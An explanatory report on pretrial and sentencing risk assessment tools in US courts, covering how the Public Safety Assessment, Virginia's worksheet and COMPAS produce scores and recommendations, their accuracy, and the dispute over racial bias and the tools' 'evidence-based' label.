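# Risk assessment tools in US criminal courts and how optional scores became standard practice

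## Where risk scores enter a criminal case and what it means for one to be the default

A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the likelihood of a later event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. US criminal courts use these tools mainly soon after arrest, when a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, and after conviction, when a judge chooses the sentence. Judges use the Public Safety Assessment for bail decisions. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded it, and courts can use it for free. COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), began as case-management software for corrections departments and later spread into sentencing. Virginia's sentencing guidelines include a risk assessment worksheet that identifies drug and property offenders who could serve a sentence outside prison.

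At first, judges could choose whether to use risk scores. Many courts now have a score in every eligible case, and some states require one by statute. People often say the tools have become the default, which can mean several different things. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a criminal case proceeds.

### One felony case, from arrest to sentence

Suppose police arrest a man for burglary, a felony (roughly, a crime that can bring more than a year in prison). They take him to jail for booking, where staff record his identity and the charge. A judge then makes the pretrial decision, which is whether to release him before trial and on what conditions. This usually happens at the first appearance, the hearing where a defendant learns the charges. In Hamilton County, Ohio, one of 14 municipal judges generally handles a felony defendant's first appearance, before a grand jury has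 taken up the case. The decision takes minutes, according to the title of a report on these hearings by the local television station WCPO, *One decision, made in minutes*.

The judge can set money bail, also called a secured bond. The defendant, or someone acting for him, must then put up cash or property before he leaves jail, and gets it back when the case ends if he has kept to the terms of release. Defendants who cannot raise the sum often go to a commercial bond company, which guarantees it for a nonrefundable fee. Petis (2024), in *Navigating Bail Reform in America*, puts the usual fee at 10 to 15 percent, so a defendant who uses a bond company for $10,000 bail pays at least $1,000. The judge can also release the defendant without money bail, either on recognizance, where he simply promises to return, or on an unsecured bond, where he owes a stated sum only if he fails to appear. The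 judge can add conditions such as supervision, a curfew or an electronic monitor. For some charges, the law allows preventive detention, which means jail with no chance to post bail.

A risk score can first appear when a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes how scores reached judges in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. After booking, a pretrial services officer, who worked for the courts, interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist. Within 24 hours, the officer presented the defendant, the alleged incident and the result to a judge, usually by phone. The judge heard only "low," "moderate" or "high," not the number of points, and decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charge. Other tools need no interview. The Public Safety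 Assessment uses only existing records and, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, estimates the likelihood of a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime.

In the Kentucky call, the number of points was the risk score, and "moderate" was the risk level, a label based on where the score falls relative to set cut-offs. A recommendation adds an action for the judge to take at a given level, such as releasing everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. Albright stresses the distinction between predictions and recommendations because the same predictions fit many different recommendations, and somebody has to choose among them. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels when a new law in June 2011 added a recommendation for low and moderate cases. After that, judges had to give a reason for departing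 from the recommendation, which is called an override, but in practice a word or two to the officer, such as "flight risk," was enough.

Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, which don't normally involve a new risk score. The earlier score may still matter, because research that Albright cites has found that jail before trial makes a conviction more likely.

After the plea, a probation or corrections officer writes a presentence report on the person's background and record for the sentencing judge. A risk score can appear for the second time in this report, which the defense and prosecution can usually read too. In the best-known example, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges arising from a 2013 drive-by shooting. *Risk Assessment*, a journalistic explainer from The Appeal, recounts that his presentence investigation included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high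 risk on every dimension the tool covers, and that he was sentenced to at least six years in prison. By then, whether Loomis would turn up in court no longer mattered. Many tools used at sentencing instead predict rearrest within two years, a period too long to be of much use for a bail decision. The judge must also weigh how much punishment the crime deserves, which has no place in decisions before conviction.

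Further scores follow in prison, at the parole hearing and under supervision, but by then the case has left the trial judge.

### A ladder of dependence

Courts vary widely in how much depends on the risk score. Their practices can be ranked from those that leave the judge the most discretion to those that leave the least.

| Arrangement | Does a score exist? | Must the judge consider it? | Must the judge follow the recommendation? |
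|---|---|---|---|
| No score | No | No | No |
| Score on request | Only if someone asks | No | No |
| Score routinely in the file | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to consider | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presumption | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the judge finds a reason against it |
| Binding rule | Yes | Nothing is left to weigh | Always |

Judges assess risk even without a score. Widgery (2020), in *The Statutory Framework of Pretrial Release*, a survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures, points out that state laws have for decades directed judges to consider criminal history, missed court dates and ties to the community, and to judge the risk from experience. Risk assessment tools use much the same facts but give each a fixed weight.

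Arizona's court rules require some courts to use a risk assessment tool (RAT) but attach no outcome to the score, which leaves the judge free to decide. Under the rules, as reproduced in Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *State laws on RATs*, courts that run pretrial services "shall use" an approved tool "to assist in determining" the likelihood of a new crime or a missed court date.

An Oklahoma bill shows the difference between a presumption and a duty to consider, because it appears to have moved from the first to the second. As introduced in January, the Oklahoma Legislature's *Senate Bill 1618* (2026) required judges to presume the assessment accurate and to set bail consistent with the rating. Only the state could rebut the presumption, and only by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. A judge who departed from the rating had to put the facts and reasons on record. The Oklahoma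 House of Representatives' announcement that the bill had become law, *Public Protection Act Signed into Law* (2026), described a requirement that courts consider the assessments. *Oklahoma Advances Risk-Based Pretrial Decisions with Senate Bill 1618*, a supportive article by the advocacy group Right on Crime, praised the law for preserving judicial independence. On those accounts, the presumption was dropped between January and June. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

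Presumptions also differ enormously in how hard they are to override, so knowing that a state has one tells the reader little by itself. In Kentucky, a judge could override the presumption with two words on the phone, while Oklahoma's draft would have required something close to a small trial.

Albright instead uses a spectrum of four settings. The decision-maker may get no algorithmic information, predictions only, or predictions with recommendations, or may have no say because rules built on the algorithm dictate the outcome. The spectrum sorts courts by what reaches the judge, while the ladder sorts them by what the judge must do about it. If every score comes with a recommendation but the judge has no duty to read either, the arrangement is weak on the ladder and fairly strong on the spectrum. That difference matters because recommendations can change decisions by themselves, as Albright's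 study of Kentucky found. The ladder better suits the history of statutes and court rules, since those mostly change duties.

Few people support making risk scores binding. The Appeal thought it extremely unlikely that any jurisdiction would take people out of these decisions. Supporters of the tools tend to ask that courts be required to use an assessment, not to follow its score. In *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), published in October, the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, urges legislators to require a validated assessment (one whose scores have been checked against real outcomes) at the earliest bail decision, and adds that it should never be the sole basis for detention.

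### Always produced, always considered, always followed

A default is what happens if nobody acts to change it. The claim that risk scores have become the default can therefore mean that a score is produced, considered or followed unless someone decides otherwise, and each needs its own evidence.

Producing a risk score is the default if an officer runs the tool on every eligible defendant without waiting for a request, and a judge or county that doesn't want a score has to opt out. This is the simplest kind of default to establish, and rules, contracts and court files can all prove it.

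Consideration is much harder to verify. A statute can require a judge to weigh the score, and the judge can say in court that she did, but nobody else can observe it. Even Albright's data on about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions did not show what the officer and the judge had discussed in any of them.

We can measure how often judges follow a tool's recommendations by comparing them with the judges' decisions. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges agreed with 84 percent of the recommendations to detain and 47 percent of the recommendations to release, according to Human Rights Watch figures in The Appeal's explainer. A court can therefore use a tool and still reject about half of its recommendations to release. The 84 percent figure also doesn't show how often the score changed a judge's decision, because some of those judges would have jailed the same defendants without it.

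### From parole boards to bail hearings

Prediction by checklist entered criminal justice through parole. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick 2020) dates one of the first tools to 1927. It used 21 factors to predict who would succeed on parole and, like later checklists, added a point for each factor that applied. Such predictions were useful to parole boards because, under the indeterminate sentences of the time, a judge set a range, say three to five years, and the board later decided when within that range the prisoner was safe to release. Trial judges had less use for them, since they had wide latitude and rarely had to explain a sentence. The tools were also inaccurate. In one study that Humerick cites, early assessments that marked people as dangerous were wrong twice as often as they were right.

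Bail came next, in the early 1960s, when the Manhattan Bail Project began interviewing defendants about jobs, family and home, and recommending release without bail for those with strong local ties. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *Where are PRAI being used* (PRAI are pretrial risk assessment instruments) dates Baltimore's pretrial tool to 1966, with several major revisions since. That year Congress also passed a Bail Reform Act, which Petis describes as an attempt to base federal bail on defendants' risk instead of their means. Kentucky adopted a pretrial tool in 1976.

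From the mid-1970s, legislatures turned toward retribution, the idea that a sentence should depend on what a person did, not on what he might do next. Fixed terms and guidelines replaced open-ended sentencing ranges, and forecasts of future crime lost most of their purpose at sentencing. They gained a purpose at bail hearings, where the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 and similar laws in almost every state required judges to consider danger to the public as well as the risk of flight, but gave them no data for doing so.

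Risk tools began returning to sentencing in the 1990s, when Virginia started work on its worksheet. Sentencing guidelines loosened around 2000, and Humerick links the spread of the new tools to the discretion judges regained. Efforts to shrink prison populations gave legislatures another reason to adopt the tools.

### How widespread the tools are

In the most recent count, from January 29, 2026, *Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026), a presentation to Hawaii's legislators, listed 24 states, including Hawaii, with bail laws that provide for pretrial risk assessment. The count does not include Oklahoma's new act or separate states that require a tool from states that only allow one.

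In November 2020, Widgery found seven states whose statutes required courts to adopt or consider risk assessments in at least some cases (Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii, Indiana, Kentucky, New Jersey and Vermont) and eight more whose statutes authorized or encouraged a statewide tool. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *Many states require or recommend the use of a pretrial RAT* draws on a database that lists 13 states with a requirement. Most of the difference probably comes from court orders, which the database includes. For example, Nevada's supreme court ordered the use of a statewide tool in 2019, and a 2020 presentation to the Montana Legislature listed nine state judicial branches that had required or adopted one.

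Risk assessment tools are used much more widely than the statutes provide for, because counties adopt them on their own. The Community Justice Exchange (2019), which opposes the tools, found them in the pretrial systems of at least 41 states and 1,000 of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. It counted more than 150 different tools, while Widgery put the number at about two dozen, so the two evidently counted local variants differently. In North Carolina, 13 of the 19 counties that answered a survey used some form of assessment, according to the UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*.

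The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's 2017 *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, a federally funded survey of 43 states, found that the use of standard statewide tools varies widely by stage of the case. Ninety percent of states had one for supervising people on parole, and 27 percent had one for pretrial decisions. Another 54 percent left the choice of pretrial tools to local jurisdictions. The scan also reports that a large majority of states require assessment at various stages, but the researchers asked only states that already had a statewide tool, and just 11 answered for the pretrial stage.

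Around 2020, almost half of the states used a risk tool at sentencing in at least some types of case. This figure is rougher than those for the six stages in that survey, which did not include sentencing.

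## How the tools turn a person's record into a score and a recommendation

Risk assessment tools differ in how they compute a score and in how much of the calculation outsiders can check. The Public Safety Assessment is the easiest to follow because anyone can look up the points it assigns.

### The Public Safety Assessment, point by point

Staff find nine facts in jail, court and criminal history records. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) bars them from using anything the defendant tells them, as well as juvenile records and offenses that carry no possible jail time. The facts feed a separate calculation for each of the tool's three outcomes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points:

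| Fact about the defendant | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
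| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

The developers weighted each fact by how strongly it was linked to the outcome in their data, so a pending charge adds more to the new-arrest total than three violent convictions do.

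The tool then converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. For missing court, 3 or 4 points give a score of 4, and only the maximum of 7 points gives a 6. For a new arrest, 7 or 8 points give a 5, and 9 to 13 points give a 6. The tool converts the third total to a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is yes at 4 points or more.

Suppose the man arrested for burglary in the previous section is 22 and broke into an empty house, so the charge doesn't count as violent. He was already awaiting trial for drug possession, and last year he missed a hearing in that case, so the judge issued a warrant. Three years ago he pleaded guilty, in a single case, to a felony theft and a misdemeanor, and got six months in jail.

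On the scale for missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for a prior conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total of 4 points converts to a score of 4. On the scale for a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor, 1 for the felony, 1 for the missed hearing and 2 for the jail sentence. The total of 10 points converts to a score of 6, the highest possible. His violence total is 2 points, which is too low for a flag.

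Several of those points depend on counting rules. His one guilty plea counts as two convictions because the manual's rule is to count charges rather than cases. The missed hearing counts regardless of his excuse, unless he was in custody that day or the judge withdrew the warrant the same day. If police had arrested him just after his 23rd birthday, he would have had 8 points toward his new-arrest score, making that score 5. The violence flag also depends on which offenses each jurisdiction lists as violent.

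Software calculates the results. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, and courts may not combine the three results into one number.

### The same score in different places

A table called the release conditions matrix turns the two scores, in this case a 4 and a 6, into a recommendation for the judge. One score runs down the side and the other across the top. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* describes the matrix as local policy, which each court system must develop before it starts using the tool.

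Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* places the burglary defendant in Release Level 3, which means release with court date reminders, a weekly check-in, and any conditions the judge adds. Level 3 is the county's highest level, so no combination of scores leads to a recommendation of jail.

The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places him in Risk Level V based on the same two scores and recommends a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases him. At 23, his new-arrest score would drop to 5, moving him to Risk Level IV, where the recommendation is release with intensive supervision. In Boone County, he would be at Level 3 at either age.

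New Jersey would be stricter still. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 6 on either scale produces a preliminary "No Release Recommended," which stands if the charge is serious enough for the law to allow detention, as burglary is. The framework also has rules that bypass the score, so a judge can't assume that a recommendation against release came from the statistics. A defendant charged with murder or with possessing a machine gun gets "No Release Recommended" even with the lowest scores, and some lesser charges make the recommendation one step stricter.

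Arizona once used another method. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Decision Making Framework (DMF) Matrix (Arizona Sites)* (2015) added the two scores together and color-coded the sum, with red for 9 or higher. The burglary defendant's total of 10 would have been red, meaning maximum conditions if released.

The predictions about this man are identical in all four places, but the recommendations differ because local officials made different choices about how much risk justifies how much restriction. *Promoting Success*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the tool, advises that the matrix "should never include detention," yet the New Jersey and New Orleans tables both do. The judge may not notice which part is prediction and which is policy, since the *PSA Scoring App*, which calculates the scores, also has the local matrix built in.

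The same score can mean different likelihoods in different counties. In Boone County's table, a new-arrest score of 6, the worst possible, means a 70 percent chance of staying arrest-free. In the table from Tuolumne County (2024), in California, a 6 means 47 percent and a 4 means 68 percent. A Tuolumne defendant with a 4 is therefore about as likely to have a new arrest as a Boone defendant with a 6.

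### Virginia's worksheet and its 25 percent target

Virginia's worksheet for nonviolent offenders has a simpler output: a single cut-off determines whether it recommends a sentence other than prison. The legislature decided roughly what share of offenders should qualify before anyone had built the tool. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the General Assembly asked the commission in 1994 to study whether a statistical tool could identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of drug and property offenders bound for incarceration, so that judges could give them other sanctions. Data on reoffending can help identify that group, but can't establish that 25 percent is the right share to divert.

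A prosecutor or probation officer first works out what the ordinary sentencing guidelines recommend. If that is probation, nobody fills in the risk worksheet, because there is no incarceration to avoid. If it is jail or prison, and the main offense is larceny, fraud or a drug crime, the offender gets a risk score unless an exclusion applies. The exclusions cover anyone with a current or past violent felony conviction, anyone who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and anyone facing a mandatory minimum term.

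The version that Virginia adopted statewide in July 2002 gave points for the offense and the criminal record, but also for being young, male, unemployed and unmarried. Offenders who scored 35 points or less were recommended for an alternative sanction. In July 2004, Virginia raised the cut-off to 38, so an offender with 37 points would now be recommended for one too, even though his likelihood of reoffending was the same.

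The commission restudied the tool between 2010 and 2012 and recommended replacing the single worksheet with two, one for larceny and fraud and one for drugs, because separate worksheets predicted better. In fiscal year 2025, 49 percent of the 4,225 offenders with a completed risk assessment form received a recommendation for an alternative. This share isn't directly comparable to the original 25 percent because the exclusions have already removed many of the people in the legislature's larger group.

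The same commission also uses a risk score to recommend harsher sentences for sex offenders, whereas a low score can spare a thief prison. If a sex offender scores 28 points or more, the guidelines always recommend prison and raise the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, depending on the score.

States also choose which facts a tool may use. According to a guide by the maker of COMPAS, New York's rules for pretrial tools excluded age, gender and marital status, no matter how predictive they might be. The Public Safety Assessment counts age, and Virginia's 2002 worksheet counted all three.

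### How COMPAS ranks people

COMPAS requires far more information than the other two tools. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, a federal summary, lists COMPAS as having 137 items, requiring an interview and taking about an hour to complete. The items cover family, friends, work, housing, leisure and attitudes as well as the criminal record.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how the software groups the answers into as many as 41 scales. Agencies can choose which ones to run. Most describe a person's problems, such as money trouble or drug use, and are meant for planning supervision and treatment. A few are built to predict. The general recidivism scale draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early delinquency, and Northpointe designed it to predict a new offense within two years. For violent recidivism,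 the guide gives the form of the equation:

Violence score = − (w × age) − (w × age at first arrest) + (w × history of violence) + (w × vocational and educational problems) + (w × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much the item affects the score. The weights differ from item to item, but Northpointe prints them all as w. The company left the current offense out of the equation because it found that the offense didn't help predict violence in general.

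Age strongly affects the score. The guide describes a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, whose record includes three arrests for assault or domestic violence, one for a violent property offense and one for a weapon. He scores 3 out of 10 for violence, which is low. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8 with the same record. A young, unemployed person who has failed on supervision can score medium or high even with no violent arrests. Northpointe recommends a close look at such cases and expects staff to disagree with the computed risk about 10 percent of the time.

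The equation produces a raw number, usually negative, that means little by itself. COMPAS therefore ranks the person against a norm group, a sample of people assessed earlier, and reports which tenth of the group the person falls in. It labels tenths 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people, a raw violence score of −1.3 falls in the seventh tenth and is labeled medium, while a score of −1.1 falls in the eighth and is labeled high.

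A COMPAS score is a person's rank relative to a norm group, not a probability. About three in ten members of the norm group will rank as high risk, no matter how many of them go on to commit violence. Northpointe warns that in a very violent norm group, a low score would not mean a low risk.

Someone also has to pick the norm group, and that choice can change a person's score even when their answers stay the same. COMPAS offers eight norm groups, split by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or a composite of all three). By default, it compares women with women and men with men across all settings, but agencies can choose another group. In Wisconsin, where Eric Loomis was sentenced, the draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* aimed to identify the best comparison group for the state's prison and community assessments, which had both used the composite group until then.

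The results appear as a bar chart with scores from 1 to 10. The guide's crudest rule for reading it is "Big bars, bad – little bars, good." That rule can mislead because the same score can mean different things on different scales. A 5 for violence is medium, but a 5 for substance abuse means a problem is "highly probable."

Northpointe has disclosed much about its tool, including the inputs to the violence scale and the cut-points for the ranking, but it keeps the weights secret. Without them, nobody outside the company can recalculate a score. A defendant can check whether the officer recorded his age and arrests correctly, but not how many points each one added. Loomis made this secrecy part of his due process challenge on appeal. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that proprietary formulas have not been shown to predict better than models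 whose factors and weights anyone can read, and so reject the usual reason for accepting a secret formula.

### What an accuracy of 0.70 means

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as an AUC, short for "area under the curve." The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. A coin flip would get 0.50 and a perfect tool 1.00. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the two people correctly in about seven of ten such pairs.

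Two of the early outside checks on COMPAS came from California. In 2007, the psychologists Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden reviewed the research for the state's corrections department and found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending. In a 2010 study, David Farabee and colleagues followed 25,009 people leaving California prisons. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for predicting any new arrest and 0.65 for predicting a violent one. On the scale in Northpointe's guide, 0.70 is the bottom of the "moderate to strong" range and 0.65 is the bottom of "modest to moderate." The AUCs in the company's table of results from Michigan, New York and California range from 0.65 to about 0.74.

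The tools sort people better than chance but make many mistakes. The share of people marked high risk who reoffend depends on the cut-off and on how common reoffending is, so an AUC of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of them will. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, reports that 61 percent of the people COMPAS marked likely to reoffend in Broward County, Florida, were arrested again within two years. For predictions of violent crime, the figure was 20 percent. Violent crime is rarer, so even a tool that ranks people fairly well will mark many who never commit any.

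A tool that is accurate in one place may not be in another, so counties commission local validations. One of the most recent, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), calculated AUCs for the missed-court and new-arrest scores in that South Dakota county and tested the predictions separately by race and by gender.

### The dispute over racial bias

Researchers had argued over race and COMPAS for years before ProPublica took up the issue. A 2008 study by Fass and colleagues concluded that the tool's accuracy varied widely by ethnicity. Northpointe objected that the researchers had outcomes for only 276 people, and that just one white person among them had reoffended. The company's objection was reasonable, because one case can't support an estimate of accuracy.

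ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then looked for new charges over the next two years. Most defendants in Broward answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk, was 44.9 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. COMPAS had rated 47.7 percent of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders.

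Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. Judges want to know what a score means, and the company argued that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants, a property statisticians call calibration. ProPublica's data largely support this claim. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

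Both sides had their numbers right, as a hypothetical example shows. A tool rates people in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, people rated "high" have a 60 percent chance of a new arrest, and people rated "low" have a 20 percent chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high, new arrest | 300 | 150 |
| Rated high, no new arrest | 200 | 100 |
| Rated low | 500 | 750 |
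| Rated low, new arrest | 100 | 150 |
| Rated low, no new arrest | 400 | 600 |
| All with a new arrest | 400 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

The labels mean the same thing in each group, yet among people with no new arrest, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to be rated "high." The tool misses a quarter of Group A's new arrests and half of Group B's. These differences arise entirely because 40 percent of Group A has a new arrest, compared with 30 percent of Group B. These percentages are the groups' base rates.

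The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put the general rule in one equation. Let p be the base rate, V the share of people rated high who have a new arrest, and M the share of new arrests that the tool misses. Then:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

If V is the same for two groups and p differs, the false positive rate and the miss rate can't both be the same unless the tool makes no false positives. A team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg independently proved a similar result. Northpointe therefore could not have satisfied ProPublica just by finding better weights for an imperfect tool. It would have had to let a high-risk label mean different things for Black and white defendants, for instance by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which raises its own legal and moral problems.

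The proof does not establish whether the base rates are reliable. The tools predict arrests, and arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a calibrated score presents that disparity to the judge as a difference in risk. Validation studies that compare predictions by race, as Policy Research Associates did in Pennington County, can't detect this when they measure accuracy against recorded arrests.

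Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) build on that objection in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that lower accuracy in predicting arrests is not a loss if the arrest data were skewed to begin with. This responds to the usual argument against fairness adjustments, which is that they make predictions less accurate and so lead courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalyzed the Broward data with methods meant to separate the effect of race from factors correlated with it. They found racial bias in the data and more of it in the models' predictions. They also found that fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy in predicting who will commit violent crime, which is what courts most want to know.

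Their argument weakens the claim that greater fairness must reduce public safety, but it doesn't overturn the proof, which holds for any outcome with unequal base rates. The evidence about COMPAS itself is less direct. The article treats the Broward records as the tool's training data, but the people in them were arrested in 2013 and 2014, after Northpointe had built its scales from earlier samples. A regression model fitted to the Broward records can amplify bias, but that doesn't prove Northpointe's formula does so to the same degree, and the comparison is hard to settle because the formula's weights are secret.

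## How the tools came to be called evidence-based

An AUC measures how well a tool predicts, not whether judges would predict worse without it or whether courts that use it get better results, such as fewer people in jail with no more crime. A tool that predicts well can change nothing if judges ignore it or had already guessed the same risk. A tool that predicts better than judges can still do harm if local officials attach a harsh recommendation to the score. Corrections agencies and court leaders used the phrase "evidence-based" for tools that had been shown to predict well, and often wrote as if those tools had also been shown to improve judges' predictions and courts' results.

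### The chief justices' resolution of 2007

The first national endorsement by court leaders came from the Conference of Chief Justices, whose members head the state court systems, and the Conference of State Court Administrators. In 2006 both groups backed a sentencing reform project at the National Center for State Courts, a research and support organization. The center asked both groups' members what the project should do. *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (Casey, Warren and Elek 2011) reports that the two leading answers were to expand evidence-based practices and risk and needs assessment, and to promote alternatives to prison. A needs assessment lists problems that treatment might change, such as drug use or friends who commit crimes.

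In August 2007 the two groups adopted the Conference of Chief Justices' *In Support of Sentencing Practices that Promote Public Safety and Reduce Recidivism* (2007). One of its opening "whereas" clauses states that research has shown validated tools to be "critical in reducing recidivism," meaning reoffending. In the part that follows, the members resolved to support sentencing and corrections policies that research had shown to reduce reoffending, and urged judges to learn about effective local programs and use them. That part doesn't mention the tools, so the resolution didn't require courts to score defendants. But the opening clause treated it as settled that validated tools help reduce reoffending, when validation shows only that a tool predicts it. In the same year, the review for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending.

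Federal agencies and foundations brought the idea to judges. Also in August 2007, the National Institute of Corrections, a Justice Department agency that advises prisons and probation departments, sponsored a paper on what evidence-based practice meant for state courts. Warren (2007), a former president of the National Center for State Courts, was its main author. He repeated the argument for an audience of lawyers in *Evidence-Based Sentencing* (2009), where he blamed existing sentencing policies for record reoffending and the world's highest incarceration rates. In 2010 the institute published a framework for evidence-based decision making in local justice systems, in which it complained that prosecutors and defense lawyers in most places negotiated pleas without knowing the defendant's risk or needs.

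The Pew Charitable Trusts paid for much of the work that followed. In January 2011 the Conference of Chief Justices thanked Pew in a resolution, *In Appreciation to The Pew Charitable Trusts*, and noted that many chief justices were now promoting evidence-based practices in sentencing. Pew also helped fund the National Center's 2011 guide for sentencing judges, which Warren co-wrote.

### What the 2011 guide recommended

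A working group of judges, court and probation officials, researchers, a prosecutor and a public defender agreed on the guide's nine principles. The group limited the guide to people convicted of felonies who were eligible for probation. Under the first principle, a judge could use risk and needs information to decide how to manage and reduce a person's risk, but should not use it to make a sentence more or less severe.

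Under the guide, a judge who thinks a burglary deserves three years shouldn't add a fourth because the burglar scored high. She may use the assessment in deciding whether he can serve the sentence on probation and whether he needs drug treatment. The score should "never be determinative" even for those decisions, because risk changes and the answer also depends on what supervision and treatment the county can offer. The working group wanted training to teach judges that "high risk" does not mean "need to incarcerate."

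Decisions about managing risk can also affect the severity of a sentence. Casey and colleagues accept that an extremely high-risk person who committed a more serious offense may have to go to prison if no available program can address his risk, even though his culpability alone doesn't require it. The prison term, they say, must still be proportionate to the crime. Within that limit, the assessment can help decide between prison and probation, which most defendants would regard as a question of severity.

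The working group was bolder about producing the scores. Its fifth principle was that jurisdictions should "strive to provide" assessments for all probation-eligible offenders, at every stage from plea bargaining on. Under the guide, jurisdictions would therefore produce scores routinely, judges could choose whether to rely on them, and the scores would not affect the severity of punishment. In August 2011, the Conference of Chief Justices backed a milder version with *In Support of the Guiding Principles on Using Risk and Needs Assessment*. It supported making the information "available" to judges and encouraged courts to review the principles and use the information in sentencing.

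Most of the research in the guide concerned treatment. It followed the risk-needs-responsivity model, which holds that agencies should give high-risk people intensive programs that target the problems most closely linked to crime and suit how each person learns. One study followed more than 13,000 people in 53 community treatment facilities and found that most programs lowered reoffending among high-risk participants and raised it among low-risk ones. In the most striking case, reoffending fell by 32 percent in the high-risk group and rose by 29 percent in the low-risk group, relative to a comparison group. A likely reason for the increase is that the program mixed low-risk people with more committed offenders and took them away from jobs and family. Another analysis linked programs that followed all three principles to a 26 percent drop in reoffending.

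These findings about results give a probation department good reason to sort people by risk before assigning them to programs. They don't establish that a judge who reads a risk score will choose a better sentence. That depends on whether the judge understands the score, whether it changes her decision, and whether the right program exists and has room. The research that Casey and colleagues summarize in their case for the tools does not compare courts that gave judges the scores with courts that did not.

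### The bar association and the Model Penal Code

The American Bar Association, the largest organization of US lawyers, also urged states to adopt risk assessment tools, in policy proposals that the Wisconsin Supreme Court later cited in the Loomis case. It argued, much as the guide did, that low-risk people may become more likely to reoffend if they are locked up alongside riskier ones.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, went further. It wrote the Model Penal Code, a template that many states used when they rewrote their criminal laws. According to Reitz and Klingele (2019), the institute approved a new version of the code's sentencing half in 2017, after 15 years of drafting. One section is titled "Evidence-Based Sentencing; Offender Treatment Needs and Risk of Reoffending." It directs a state's sentencing commission to develop tools that estimate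 the risk of future crime, and permits the commission to build them into the sentencing guidelines once they prove reliable enough. It also directs the commission to look for unusually low-risk people among those facing prison, and lets judges give them a shorter term or a community sentence, even where a mandatory minimum would otherwise apply.

Under the code, a risk estimate can affect how much punishment someone gets, which the 2011 guide had ruled out. The guide excluded Virginia's worksheet and the institute's unfinished draft from its scope because both used risk to place people in sentencing categories instead of planning how to reduce their reoffending. A legislator who heard that national experts endorsed evidence-based sentencing could have been hearing about either use of risk, setting punishment or planning how to reduce reoffending.

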